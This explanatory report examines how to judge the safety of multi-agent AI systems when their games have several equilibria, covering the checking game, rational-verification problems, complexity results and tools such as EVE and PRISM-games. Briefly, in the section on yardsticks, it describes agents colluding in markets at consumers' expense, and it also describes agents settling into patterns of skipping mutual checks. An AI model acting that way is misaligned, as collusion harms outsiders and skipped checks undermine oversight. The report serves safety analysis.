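# Should a multi-agent AI system be judged safe in its best, worst or likely equilibrium?

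## Games with more than one equilibrium, and an example

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents in which one agent's actions can affect what the others do or know. As the term is used in 2026, an agent is a language model running in a loop. It plans a step, takes it using the tools it has, reads the result and plans again. A company that owns every agent can set all the instructions and test the whole system. The case is harder when two companies each build an agent and the agents meet, for instance to agree on a purchase. Each company can test its own agent thoroughly and still not know how the pair will behave.

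Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, observed that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government, describe a "joint evaluation gap" in which no single company can evaluate a system that combines its agent with other companies' agents, because it cannot inspect those agents or run them in its own test environment. It can build stand-ins for them, perhaps from further copies of its own agent, but the test is only as good as the company's guess about how the other agents behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises deployers to test for behaviour that arises from interaction even when each agent has passed its own evaluation.

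Some evidence suggests that the worry is more than theoretical. *Worse Together* (2026) reports that giving each user a separate agent can itself create coordination problems and leave the group worse off. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) give a general proof that agents which are provably safe alone can produce unsafe behaviour as a group. They define an agent as unsafe if it ever asks a computer to run a program from some dangerous class, so their definition does not involve payoffs.

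Incentives can create the same gap even when neither agent has a hidden defect. Suppose each developer tests its agent against copies of itself, and the agent passes because the copies are careful with one another. Once deployed, it meets another developer's agent. If each agent has some reason to expect the other to be careless, carelessness may be the sensible response for both, and they can settle into a careless pattern that neither has a reason to leave. Had their early interactions gone differently, the same two agents might have settled into a careful pattern that was just as stable. Whether the system is judged safe therefore depends on which stable pattern is considered.

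As of mid-2026, companies' agents still rarely meet in this way. Reid and colleagues mention the firm Pactum, whose agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but people still bargain for the suppliers. Reid and colleagues treat agents on both sides as a near-term extension of a system that already works.

### Players, strategies and equilibria

In game theory, a game has a set of players, and each player has a set of strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a strategy as a program that specifies which action a player takes at every point where the player might have to choose. This is nearly literal for a software agent, because its model, prompt and tools together determine how it responds to any situation it may encounter. In a game where each player moves once, without seeing the other's move, a strategy is an action.

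A *strategy profile* assigns one strategy to each player. Each profile leads to an outcome, and a player's *payoff* is a number that ranks that outcome for that player, with higher numbers being better. Payoffs describe which outcomes an agent's choices tend towards, so an agent can have them without wanting anything in the human sense.

Write uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for the payoff to player i when it plays sᵢ and everyone else plays s₋ᵢ. The strategy sᵢ is a *best reply* to s₋ᵢ if

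uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ) for every strategy t open to player i.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Two players may still both be able to gain by changing together.

A *pure* strategy picks one course of action with certainty. A *mixed* strategy assigns probabilities to several, and its payoff is the average of their payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. A mixed strategy is a natural description of a language model agent, because the model usually samples its output and the same prompt can lead to different actions. An equilibrium is pure if every player's strategy is pure, and mixed otherwise.

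In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. The proof uses a rule that adjusts any strategy profile by shifting each player's probabilities towards the pure strategies that would give that player a higher payoff than their current mix. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one profile unchanged. At that profile, no player could get a higher payoff by switching to a pure strategy, so it is an equilibrium. The proof does not rule out there being more than one.

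The theorem also does not establish what the players will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an equilibrium in economics to a physical system at rest, and describes equilibrium concepts in both fields as tools for analysis, not predictions of what an observer will see. Players who are already at an equilibrium have no reason to change strategy alone, but they may never reach it.

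### The checking game

Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000, realises partway through the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit in its access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. One of the remedies they list is to have both sides' agents set out the terms in a structured acknowledgement before either commits.

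The checking game reduces this sort of situation to two choices. Agents A and B, from different developers, complete a joint transaction. Before committing, each either checks the instructions the other is acting on or skips the check, and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
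| **A skips** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are stipulated, but a simple story fits them. If both agents check, they leave a record that both companies accept, and the deal is worth most to everyone. If only one checks, it spends time and settles little, because half of the record is missing, while the agent that skipped closes quickly and gets some benefit from the other's care. If neither checks, the deal is quick and takes little effort, but it occasionally goes wrong.

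The system also needs a *safety property*, meaning a precise statement that is true or false of each run. Here it is that both agents check. (For systems that run for many steps, researchers usually write such properties in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time.)

The game has two pure equilibria, one where A and B both check and one where both skip. If B checks, A gets 4 by checking and 3 by skipping, so A's best reply is to check. If B skips, A gets 0 by checking and 2 by skipping, so A's best reply is to skip. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for B. The cells where only one of them checks are not equilibria. Where only A checks, A would gain 2 by skipping and B would gain 1 by checking. If both switch at once, only B checks, and each again has a reason to switch.

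There is also a mixed equilibrium. Nash showed that in any equilibrium a player puts probability only on pure strategies that are best replies to what the others are doing. An agent that sometimes checks and sometimes skips must therefore get the same payoff from each. Let q be the probability that B checks. Then A expects

- from checking: 4q + 0(1 − q) = 4q
- from skipping: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

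The two are equal when 3q = 2, so q = 2/3. By symmetry, A must also check with probability 2/3, and each agent's expected payoff is then 8/3, or about 2.67. Each agent's payoffs determine the other's probability. If the agents choose independently, both check with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, exactly one checks with probability 4/9, and neither checks with probability 1/9. So in this equilibrium the safety property holds in fewer than half of all runs.

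The game has no other equilibria. If one agent is certain to check or certain to skip, the other's only best reply is to do the same. So if either agent mixes, both must, and only a probability of 2/3 makes them indifferent.

The mixed equilibrium is fragile. If A thinks the probability that B checks is even slightly above 2/3, A does strictly better by always checking, and if it is slightly below, by always skipping. The safe outcome therefore depends on trust, since an agent does better by checking only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will check too. Risk dominance is based on this need for trust, and it favours both-skip here.

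Game theorists call this game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 language models from seven developers on 38 games, including a stag hunt with exactly these payoffs, so the theory can be compared with how the models played.

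The checking game differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma. In the checking game, both agents do best when both check, but they can still end up skipping. Swapping the 4s and 3s in the table, so that skipping against a checker is worth 4 and mutual checking is worth 3, gives the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses. Skipping is then the better choice whatever the other agent does, so both-skip is the only equilibrium. That system is unsafe in its best, worst and likely equilibrium, since all three are the same.

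Nash recognized this difficulty in 1951. He called a game *solvable* only if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that replacing one player's strategy in any equilibrium with that player's strategy from another always gives an equilibrium. The checking game fails this test. If A plays its part in both-check while B plays its part in both-skip, the result is a *mismatch*, in which each agent's action would make sense if the other were playing the same equilibrium. One of the small examples in Nash's paper also has two pure equilibria and a mixed one. Nash labels it unsolvable and turns to experiment, adding that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" one of the two pure equilibria.

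### Four questions about one system

Anyone who has to judge whether the pair of agents is safe could be asking any of the following.

1. Is at least one equilibrium safe?
2. Is every equilibrium safe?
3. How much is lost in the worst equilibrium, compared with the best that the agents could achieve together?
4. Which equilibrium will the agents in fact reach?

In the checking game, the answer to the first question is yes, because the property is certain to hold when both agents check. The answer to the second is no, because the property never holds when both skip. In the mixed equilibrium, the property holds in some runs and fails in others, so someone has to decide what probability is good enough. Any threshold above zero leaves the second answer unchanged, because both-skip would still fail it.

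A developer who reports that the system has a safe equilibrium and a critic who reports that it has an unsafe one are both right about the same table, and more testing of either agent alone would not settle their disagreement. The third and fourth questions require more than the table and the property. To answer the third, we must decide how to add up payoffs and what to compare the total with. To answer the fourth, we need a theory of how agents come to play one equilibrium rather than another, or data on what they do. This report answers both questions for this game later.

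### Best and worst by what yardstick?

Which equilibrium is "best" or "worst" depends on the measure used to rank them. The literature uses three measures, and it is easy to switch from one to another without noticing.

The safety property is one. By this measure an equilibrium passes or fails, or passes with some probability, and the agents' gains are irrelevant.

The equilibria can also be ranked by the agents' own payoffs. Nash defined a player's upper and lower values as the highest and lowest payoffs that the player gets in any equilibrium. In the checking game these are 4 and 2 for both agents. Ranking by payoff puts both-check first, the mixed equilibrium second and both-skip last, which matches the ranking by the safety property. This match depends on the particular payoffs. If mutual skipping gave each agent 5 instead of 2, both-check and both-skip would still be equilibria, but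 the unsafe one would now have the highest payoff. A proof that agents tend towards their highest-payoff equilibrium would then imply that they tend towards the unsafe one.

The payoffs may also not determine which equilibrium is best. In another of Affonso's games, the battle of the sexes, the players get 10 and 7 if they both choose one option, 7 and 10 if they both choose the other, and nothing if they differ. The best equilibrium for the first player is the worst pure equilibrium for the second. Adding the payoffs avoids this problem only if we assume that a unit counts the same for both agents. Nash, writing about cooperative games, thought it unnecessarily restrictive to assume that different players' payoffs can be compared.

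Neither measure counts effects on people outside the game. In a small example from Franco and Gershenson, Alice and Bob agree that a program is safe because neither can see any direct effect on themselves, but it harms Eve. The checking game could also harm outsiders. Suppose A and B are rival sellers completing a joint sale, and they learn each other's lowest acceptable prices by reading each other's instructions. If every joint check costs buyers 5 in higher prices, the total for both-check falls from 8 to 3, below the 4 for both-skip. Both-check still satisfies the property and is better for the agents, but it is worse for the agents and buyers combined.

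Hammond and colleagues use a separate category, collusion, for cooperation between agents in settings such as markets where the rest of society does not want it. Reid and colleagues note that the companies deploying the agents typically gain from collusion while consumers bear the cost, so the companies have little reason to look for it. A safety property can cover outsiders only if whoever writes it thinks to include them, and the property "both agents check" leaves them out.

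## Checking whether a property holds in some or all equilibria

A computer can in principle answer the first two of the four questions, which are whether at least one equilibrium satisfies a given safety property and whether every equilibrium does. For the one-round checking game, a person can answer both by hand in a minute. Deployed agents act many times, remember what happened and react to it, so their strategies are programs and there are usually too many equilibria to list. The methods for this harder case come from formal verification, the part of computer science that tries to prove programs correct.

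### From every possible run to the rational ones

*Model checking* is the most successful of these methods. An engineer describes the system as a finite graph, in which each node is a state and each arrow is a step the system could take. A *run* is an endless path through the graph. The engineer writes the required property as a formula, and the model checker determines whether every run satisfies it. If any run violates the formula, most model checkers output one such run as a counterexample.

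The usual language for these formulas is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for the purpose in 1977. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, chiefly G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("in the next state") and U ("until"). Suppose that A and B play the checking game round after round, and let a stand for "A checks in this round" and b for "B checks in this round". Then:

- G(a ∧ b) means that both agents check in every round.
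- FG(a ∧ b) means that from some round onwards both agents always check.
- GF(a ∧ b) means that both agents check again and again without end, perhaps with lapses in between.

Any of these could formalize "both agents check", but the same behaviour can satisfy one and violate another. A pair that skips the check in the first round and checks in every later round violates G(a ∧ b) but satisfies the other two. A pair that checks together only in every hundredth round satisfies GF(a ∧ b) but violates the other two.

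In the repeated checking game, each agent may check or skip in any round, so every sequence of choices is a run, and all three formulas fail ordinary model checking. This result is correct but of very little use to a safety assessor, because the counterexample might be a run in which A always checks, B never does, and A gets 0 in every round when it could have got 2 by skipping.

Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016) objected in *Rational Verification* that this kind of analysis ignores what the agents are trying to achieve. In their example, eBay auctions close at a fixed deadline, so bidders try to bid at the last possible moment, which is known as sniping. A list of every bidding pattern the software permits would include sniping but give no reason to expect it over the others. They proposed *rational verification*, which takes each agent's goals as an extra input and checks whether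 the property holds in the runs that a Nash equilibrium could produce.

Wooldridge and colleagues also wrote that behaviour which no rational choice could produce will never arise in practice. That seems too strong for safety work, since a real agent may have a bug or may not have reached an equilibrium. A claim about "all" runs is easier to establish when it is restricted to equilibria, because it covers fewer runs. Ordinary model checking is therefore a sensible first step. A property that passes holds whatever the agents' goals are, so the assessor needs assumptions about those goals only if the property fails.

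### E-Nash, A-Nash and Non-Emptiness

Let M be a system together with a goal for each agent, and let φ be the property. In the basic framework a strategy is a finite-state machine that reads what has happened so far and outputs the agent's next action. It does not randomise, so each strategy profile σ produces exactly one run, written π(σ). Write NE(M) for the set of profiles that are Nash equilibria, and π(σ) ⊨ φ for "the run satisfies φ". There are three standard problems:

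- **E-Nash:** is there some σ in NE(M) such that π(σ) ⊨ φ?
- **A-Nash:** does π(σ) ⊨ φ hold for every σ in NE(M)?
- **Non-Emptiness:** does NE(M) contain any profile at all?

A single run satisfies either φ or its opposite, ¬φ, and never both. So φ fails in some equilibrium exactly when ¬φ holds in some equilibrium, which gives

A-Nash(M, φ) is "yes" if and only if E-Nash(M, ¬φ) is "no".

One algorithm can therefore answer both questions. It can also answer Non-Emptiness, which is E-Nash for a formula that is true of every run.

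A "yes" to E-Nash means that at least one safe equilibrium exists. This is useful to someone who can steer the agents towards a safe equilibrium, but it doesn't show how likely they are to reach one. A "no" is more conclusive bad news, because under every safe pattern of behaviour at least one agent would have a reason to act differently.

A "yes" to A-Nash means that the agents cannot settle into an unsafe equilibrium. This is much closer to what people usually mean by verifying a system. The answer is also "yes" when the system has no equilibrium, so an assessor should also run Non-Emptiness.

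The two problems also differ in the evidence an algorithm can give for its answer. If E-Nash succeeds, the algorithm can output the strategies that make up the safe equilibrium, and if A-Nash fails, it can output an unsafe equilibrium as a counterexample. When A-Nash succeeds, no single equilibrium can prove the answer, so anyone who relies on it must trust the search.

### How the algorithm works

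A program cannot try every possible strategy because there are infinitely many. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, search for runs instead. They assume that each agent has a goal written in LTL and cares only about whether the run meets it.

An agent that reaches its goal has no reason to deviate, so only agents that miss their goals (the "losers") might do so. A loser cannot gain by deviating if, wherever it departs from the run, the other agents can respond so that it still misses its goal. The procedure for E-Nash follows from this.

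1. Choose a set W of agents to treat as winners. The algorithm tries every possible set, and with n agents there are 2ⁿ of them.
2. For each loser, find its *punishment region*. This is the set of states from which all the other agents, acting together, can prevent it from reaching its goal whatever it does. The calculation is a two-player game between the loser and everyone else.
3. Delete all states outside the losers' punishment regions. Delete also any joint move at which a loser could escape its region by changing its own action.
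4. Search what remains for a run that satisfies φ and the goals of everyone in W. If there is one, the answer is "yes". If no choice of W produces one, the answer is "no".

The search only needs to cover runs that eventually repeat a cycle, because finite-state machines that interact without randomness must end up in one. Once the search finds a run, the strategies are easy to construct. Every agent follows the run as long as the others do, and if a loser departs from it, the others punish that agent forever.

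Before these steps, the algorithm translates each LTL goal into an automaton so that it can check the goal on a graph. The automaton reads the run and labels each state with a number. The agent reaches its goal if the smallest number that appears infinitely often is even, which is called a parity condition. This translation accounts for most of the computation.

As a first example, suppose both agents in the repeated checking game have the goal GF(a ∧ b), so each succeeds if they both check at the same time infinitely often. Let W contain both agents. There are then no losers, so the algorithm deletes nothing, and the search finds the run in which both always check. The answer to E-Nash for G(a ∧ b) is therefore "yes".

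For A-Nash with the weaker property GF(a ∧ b), the algorithm searches for an equilibrium that violates the property. Both agents lose in such a run, so W is empty. Either agent can always deny the other its goal by skipping forever, so every state lies in both punishment regions. The algorithm again deletes nothing, and it finds the run in which both skip forever. The answer to A-Nash is therefore "no", even though the safety property is the goal both agents share.

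Every run of this game that ends in a cycle is an equilibrium run, even the one in which A checks forever and B never does. In that equilibrium, A's strategy is to stop checking for good if B ever starts. Subgame perfection, a stricter notion that rules out empty threats, would not exclude this equilibrium, because once both have stopped, neither can restart joint checking alone. With these goals, restricting attention to equilibria rules out none of these runs, so rational verification gives the same answers as ordinary model checking. A yes-or-no goal does not reflect the burden on A of checking alone.

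The method also assumes that every agent sees what the others do. A can respond to B skipping a check only if A notices, and an agent from another developer may not reveal whether it checked. Gutierrez and colleagues note that with more than two agents and only partial information, the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

### The repeated checking game with payoffs

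A more informative version gives each agent a payoff in the repeated game equal to its long-run average per round, using the numbers from the one-round table. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) analyses such games, which are called mean-payoff games. In place of a punishment region, each agent has a *punishment value* at each state, which is the highest average payoff it can get from there when all the others act against it.

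In the checking game this value is always 2, because an agent can guarantee itself 2 by skipping, and the other agent can prevent it from getting more by skipping too. By the theorem in the 2022 paper, a run of this game that ends in a cycle is therefore an equilibrium run if and only if both agents average at least 2.

| Repeating cycle | A's average | B's average | Equilibrium run? |
|---|---|---|---|
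| Both check | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Both skip | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Only A checks | 0 | 3 | No |
| Only A checks, then only B checks | 1.5 | 1.5 | No |
| Both check, then only A checks | 2 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Both check once, only A checks twice, only B checks twice | 2 | 2 | Yes |

The restriction to equilibria now matters, since it excludes the run in which A checks alone forever. E-Nash for G(a ∧ b) is still "yes" and A-Nash is still "no". But repetition also creates new equilibria in which the property fails. In the fifth row B skips every other round, although both agents would do better if it always checked. The pattern is stable because each agent's strategy is to skip forever after any departure from it, even a helpful one. This equilibrium does not appear in the one-round table.

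Some properties do hold in every equilibrium here. One is

GF(exactly one agent checks) → GF(both agents check).

This formula means that if lone checks keep happening, joint checks keep happening too. In any equilibrium, each agent averages at least 2, so their total payoff must average at least 4 per round. The total is only 3 in a round with a lone check and exactly 4 in a round where both skip, so any cycle that contains a lone check must also contain a joint check, worth 8, to make up the shortfall. The answer to A-Nash for this formula is therefore "yes". The guarantee covers every equilibrium, but it is weak because two agents that skip forever also satisfy the formula.

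The 2022 paper also shows how to find the highest and lowest total payoff among the equilibria that satisfy a given property. The method is a binary search that checks whether such an equilibrium exists with a total of at least t, halving the remaining range each time. In the checking game the total lies between 0 and 8, so 10 steps locate the highest or lowest value to within 0.01. The highest total over all equilibria is 8 and the lowest is 4. Requiring GF(a ∧ b) does not raise the lowest total, because the cycle in the last row of the table satisfies that formula and has a total of 4.

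### How hard the problems are

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the size of the input. A problem in PSPACE needs memory that grows only polynomially, but it may take a very long time. For a problem in NP, every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and for one in coNP, every "no" answer has such a proof. 2EXPTIME includes much harder problems, which can take time that grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the input. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

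With LTL goals, all three problems are 2EXPTIME-complete. Gutierrez and colleagues looked for restrictions that would make them easier. One was to use GR(1), a fragment of LTL whose formulas have the form "if these things keep happening, then those things keep happening". The guarantee about lone checks above has this form.

| Agents' goals | Property | E-Nash | A-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
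| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete | In PSPACE |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time for a fixed number of agents | Same |
| Average payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete | In PSPACE |
| Average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete | In coNP |

The improvement over the first row is large. Ordinary LTL model checking is also in the class PSPACE, so in the PSPACE rows, accounting for the agents' incentives does not put the problem in a harder class. The formula G(a ∧ b) is not in GR(1) form, but an engineer can add a flag to the state that stays set after any lapse, then require that the flag be clear infinitely often.

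The last row matches the difference in evidence described earlier. A safe equilibrium is a short proof that the answer to E-Nash is "yes", and an unsafe one is a short proof that the answer to A-Nash is "no". Nobody knows of an equally short proof that every equilibrium is safe, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists in general.

*Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) studies a version of the problem that may suit a single developer better. One player, the Leader, follows a program that the analyst already has, and the analyst checks whether the Leader's payoff stays above a threshold whenever the other agents respond rationally to that program. The description of the program can allow more than one strategy, and the result then covers all of them. This could help when different versions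 of an agent implement the same protocol differently.

The same idea applies to the checking game. If A's program is to check in every round, B's best average is 4, which B can get only by checking in almost every round. Every rational response therefore gives A an average of 4 as well, and A passes at a threshold of 3. This result is much better than the one under A-Nash for the same payoffs, but it assumes that B responds to A's actual program. If B instead expects A to skip, B has no reason to check.

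Brice and colleagues show that this problem is coNP-complete for agents with parity goals or average payoffs. It is undecidable in *energy games*, where each agent tries to keep a running balance, such as fuel or money, from falling below zero. When agents discount future rewards, the problem is at least as hard as another problem whose decidability is still open.

Equilibria can be even harder to check when the environment includes random events. In *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals*, Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) consider agents in such an environment that each try to maximise the probability of reaching an LTL goal. They ask whether some equilibrium in non-random strategies satisfies the property with probability 1. With three agents this is undecidable, even if they take turns. To prove this, they build a game that simulates a simple computer with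 two counters, in which a suitable equilibrium exists exactly when the computer never halts. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a computer halts, so none can decide this version of E-Nash.

The proof depends on agents with unlimited memory, which no deployed agent has. If the analyst bounds memory, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, but the bound can also change the set of equilibria. In one small game from Hyland and colleagues, agents with a little memory have an equilibrium that agents without memory lack. In the repeated checking game, agents that must choose the same action in every round have only two equilibria, both-check and both-skip, so the pattern in which B skips every other round is no longer an equilibrium. An assessor who assumes too little memory could therefore miss an unsafe equilibrium and declare them all safe.

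Randomness also complicates the link between E-Nash and A-Nash. One profile can now lead to many runs, so a property and its opposite may both have a positive probability. In the mixed equilibrium of the one-round checking game, for example, both agents check with probability 4/9, so neither "both check" nor its opposite is certain. A search for equilibria in which the opposite is certain would miss this one. Hyland and colleagues point out that the test for A-Nash must instead search for an equilibrium in which the opposite has a probability above zero.

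### What EVE has verified

Gutierrez and colleagues implemented their algorithm in a program called the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE). They tested EVE on two standard protocols from distributed computing, treating each component as an agent with its own goal.

EVE established A-Nash results for the gossip and replica control protocols. In the gossip protocol, several servers hold copies of the same data. Each alternates between serving clients and exchanging updates with the others, and its goal is to exchange updates infinitely often. In every equilibrium, at least one server returns to serving clients infinitely often. In the replica control protocol, agents vote on who may read or write a shared item, and in every equilibrium each agent has its request granted infinitely often.

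| System | Agents | States | Edges | E-Nash time | A-Nash time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 4 | 16 | 81 | 3.5 s | 1.4 s |
| Gossip | 6 | 64 | 729 | 634 s | 336 s |
| Gossip | 7 | 128 | 2,187 | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |
| Replica control | 5 | 6 | 112 | 2.7 s | 2.9 s |
| Replica control | 8 | 9 | 1,280 | 486 s | 747 s |

These times were measured on an ordinary desktop computer with 8 GB of memory, and they compare well with other tools' times. PRALINE, for example, needed about 26 minutes per question on the five-agent replica control system. Faster hardware would help, but probably only with slightly larger systems, given how much the time grew between six and seven gossiping servers.

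A third test is closer to a typical safety question. Two robots start at opposite corners of a grid with obstacles, and each has the goal of reaching the other's starting corner. The property to check is that they never occupy the same square. In one 4 × 4 layout, no equilibrium lets both robots reach their goals without a crash, because one has nowhere to wait while the other passes. In another layout, both have somewhere to wait, and a safe equilibrium exists. The robots' goals are the same in both layouts, so the difference in results comes from the environment.

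The tools can give different results for the same system. In a three-agent example that Gutierrez and colleagues constructed, EVE found an equilibrium but PRALINE and a third tool, MCMAS, found none, because the tools define strategies differently. EVE lets agents react to one another's actions, while the other two let them react only to the resulting states. An assessor would need to know which is true of the real agents before relying on a tool's result.

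All of these systems are tiny compared with a pair of language model agents, whose possible states include every conversation they could have. Nobody could feed such a system to EVE directly, so an analyst would have to write a small model of it, with a few actions and an explicit goal for each agent, and the result would apply to that model. Brice and colleagues argue that it may be easier to identify a complex component's high-level objectives than to describe its behaviour in detail. That is plausible for a commercial agent with a clear task, but less obviously true of a language model, which may not consistently pursue the goal in its instructions. The joint evaluation gap also remains, since a company would have to guess the goals of another company's agent.

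### PRISM-games and the best equilibrium

PRISM-games is a model checker for games with random events and numerical rewards. It computes a *social-welfare-optimal* equilibrium, meaning one with the highest total payoff. (The price of stability also depends on this equilibrium.) Unlike EVE, it does not search all the equilibria for one that satisfies or violates a property, and this difference matters for safety. For games of limited length, PRISM-games works backwards from the end, choosing the best equilibrium at each state. For endless games, it approximates the answer by repeated calculation.

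An analyst might ask PRISM-games whether the agents in the one-round checking game can reach an equilibrium with a total payoff of at least 7. The answer is yes, because both-check yields 8. The lower totals in the mixed equilibrium (about 5.33) and both-skip (4) don't affect this answer. If the analyst then examines the computed equilibrium, they will see both agents checking, and the system will look safe. The output would not show that both-skip is also an equilibrium.

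The default answer therefore describes an equilibrium that is best by the agents' payoffs. If mutual skipping paid each agent 5, as in the variant considered earlier, the same query would return the equilibrium in which both skip, with a total payoff of 10. The answer to E-Nash for "both check" would still be "yes", but an analyst who relied on the computed equilibrium would miss that safe equilibrium.

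Later versions of the tool offer other ways to choose. One uses *correlated equilibria*, in which a trusted mediator picks a strategy profile at random and privately tells each agent its own part. This is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying, given what it has been told. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but a mediator can coordinate the agents' random choices in ways that independent agents cannot. In the battle of the sexes, the mediator can toss a fair coin between the two outcomes that give one player 10 and the other 7. Each player's expected payoff is then 8.5, compared with about 4.1 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

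In the checking game, the mediator cannot improve on both agents checking, which already gives each agent the highest payoff in the table. It can reduce the risk of a mismatch by telling both agents which equilibrium to play. But it is also an equilibrium for both agents to follow a mediator that always recommends skipping, so moving to correlated equilibria does not remove the unsafe case.

The other addition is a fairness criterion, which selects an equilibrium with the smallest gap between the highest and lowest agents' payoffs. This helps when the equilibrium with the highest total payoff leaves one agent with very little. It doesn't help assess safety in the checking game, where the agents' payoffs are equal in all three equilibria, so the gap is always zero.

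Work from 2026 relaxes a different assumption, that the analyst knows the probability of every random event. The analyst can instead give a range, such as a 1% to 5% chance that a message between the agents gets lost. The method then computes what the agents can achieve under the least favourable probabilities in that range. When the agents have different goals, it still selects an equilibrium with the highest total payoff, so the total may be lower than computed if they play another equilibrium.

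## What a guarantee over all equilibria leaves out

Suppose an assessor runs A-Nash and gets the answer "yes", so the safety property holds in every Nash equilibrium of the system. This guarantee covers only profiles that are equilibria of the game the assessor wrote down. Real agents can behave unsafely without contradicting it, in several ways that need different fixes.

### When there is no equilibrium

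In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. In a version for commercial agents, B could hide an inflated charge in one of two invoices when A has time to inspect only one. A wins if it inspects the inflated invoice, and otherwise B wins.

This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whichever invoices the agents choose, one of them loses and would have won by choosing the other invoice. A-Nash therefore returns "yes" for both the property "A finds the charge" and the property "A misses the charge", since no equilibrium violates either one. Gutierrez and colleagues call such an answer vacuously true.

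Repeating the game does not help. Suppose A's goal is to find the charge infinitely often and B's goal is to prevent this. If B runs a fixed program without randomness, some program for A predicts it and finds the charge every time. Likewise, if A runs such a program, some program for B always evades it. So whichever agent is losing could switch to a program that wins.

The answer to Non-Emptiness is "no" here, so the assessor should ignore both results. Gutierrez and colleagues show that this check is NP-complete when agents care about average payoffs, so whenever an equilibrium exists, there is a short proof that it does. In the one-round game, allowing mixed strategies is more informative. Each agent then picks each invoice with probability 1/2, and A finds the charge half the time. Neither property is certain to hold, so the assessor has to decide whether finding the charge half the time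 is good enough.

### Threats that no agent would carry out

Repeated games usually have the opposite problem, which is too many equilibria. According to the *folk theorem*, if players repeat a game forever and care about their long-run average payoffs, almost any result is an equilibrium result. More exactly, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game yields a given pair of average payoffs if the players could produce that pair together and each player gets at least what it can guarantee itself alone.

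In the checking game, the guaranteed amount is 2 for each agent. On a graph with A's average on one axis and B's on the other, the averages the pair can produce fill a triangle with corners at (4, 4), (0, 3) and (3, 0). The equilibrium averages fill the 40% of the triangle where both agents get at least 2. A property has to hold throughout this region to pass A-Nash, so a system may fail because of equilibria that nobody would expect.

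In some games, part of the excess comes from empty threats. In a version of the one-round checking game where A moves first and B sees A's move, B's strategy could be to skip whatever A does. A's best reply is then to skip, and B cannot do better against an agent that skips, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which both get 2. But if A did check, B would get 4 by checking and only 3 by skipping, so B would have no reason to carry out its threat to skip.

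A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such threats. It is a strategy profile that remains a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that the agents' own strategies would never produce. In the version where B sees A's choice, subgame perfection requires B to check if A checks and skip if A skips. A gets 4 by checking and 2 by skipping, so it checks. The property "both agents check" fails A-Nash in this game but holds in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) gives a similar example, in which two people may sign a document one after the other and earn money only if both sign. Neither person ever signing is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not subgame-perfect, because once one person has signed, the other would want to sign too.

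This repair doesn't rule out any of the equilibrium averages in the 40% region for the repeated checking game with simultaneous choices. If either agent leaves a pattern, both skip forever as punishment. Once they are doing that, neither can gain by checking, so the threat is credible.

Subgame perfection can also exclude too much. A company might give its agent a fixed rule never to deal again with a counterpart that breaks an agreement, and the agent may follow the rule even when forgiving would bring a higher payoff. If the assessor has dismissed this threat as irrational, the safety verdict will not cover the agent's actual behavior.

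### The temptation of chaos

A stricter kind of equilibrium is also less likely to exist. In one example game, A and B take turns either closing a deal or passing. If A closes, both get an average payoff of 1 from then on. If B closes, both average 2. If they pass forever, A averages 0 and B averages 3.

This game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies. If A plans never to close, B does best by passing forever, which leaves A with 0 when it could have had 1 by closing. So A must plan to close at some turn. But then B would close just before that turn, to get 2 instead of 1, so A would do better to wait for B by passing at every earlier turn. A can therefore plan to close at one turn at most. Subgame perfection also requires the agents' plans to be an equilibrium after that turn, even if play would never get that far. A never closes after that turn, and the first case already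 ruled this out.

Any property therefore holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game. Brice and colleagues call this problem the *temptation of chaos*. It affects their test of a single Leader, because the Leader passes if no rational response to its program exists. In Brice's example, the Leader makes no choices and always gets 0, yet passes a test that requires a payoff above 1.

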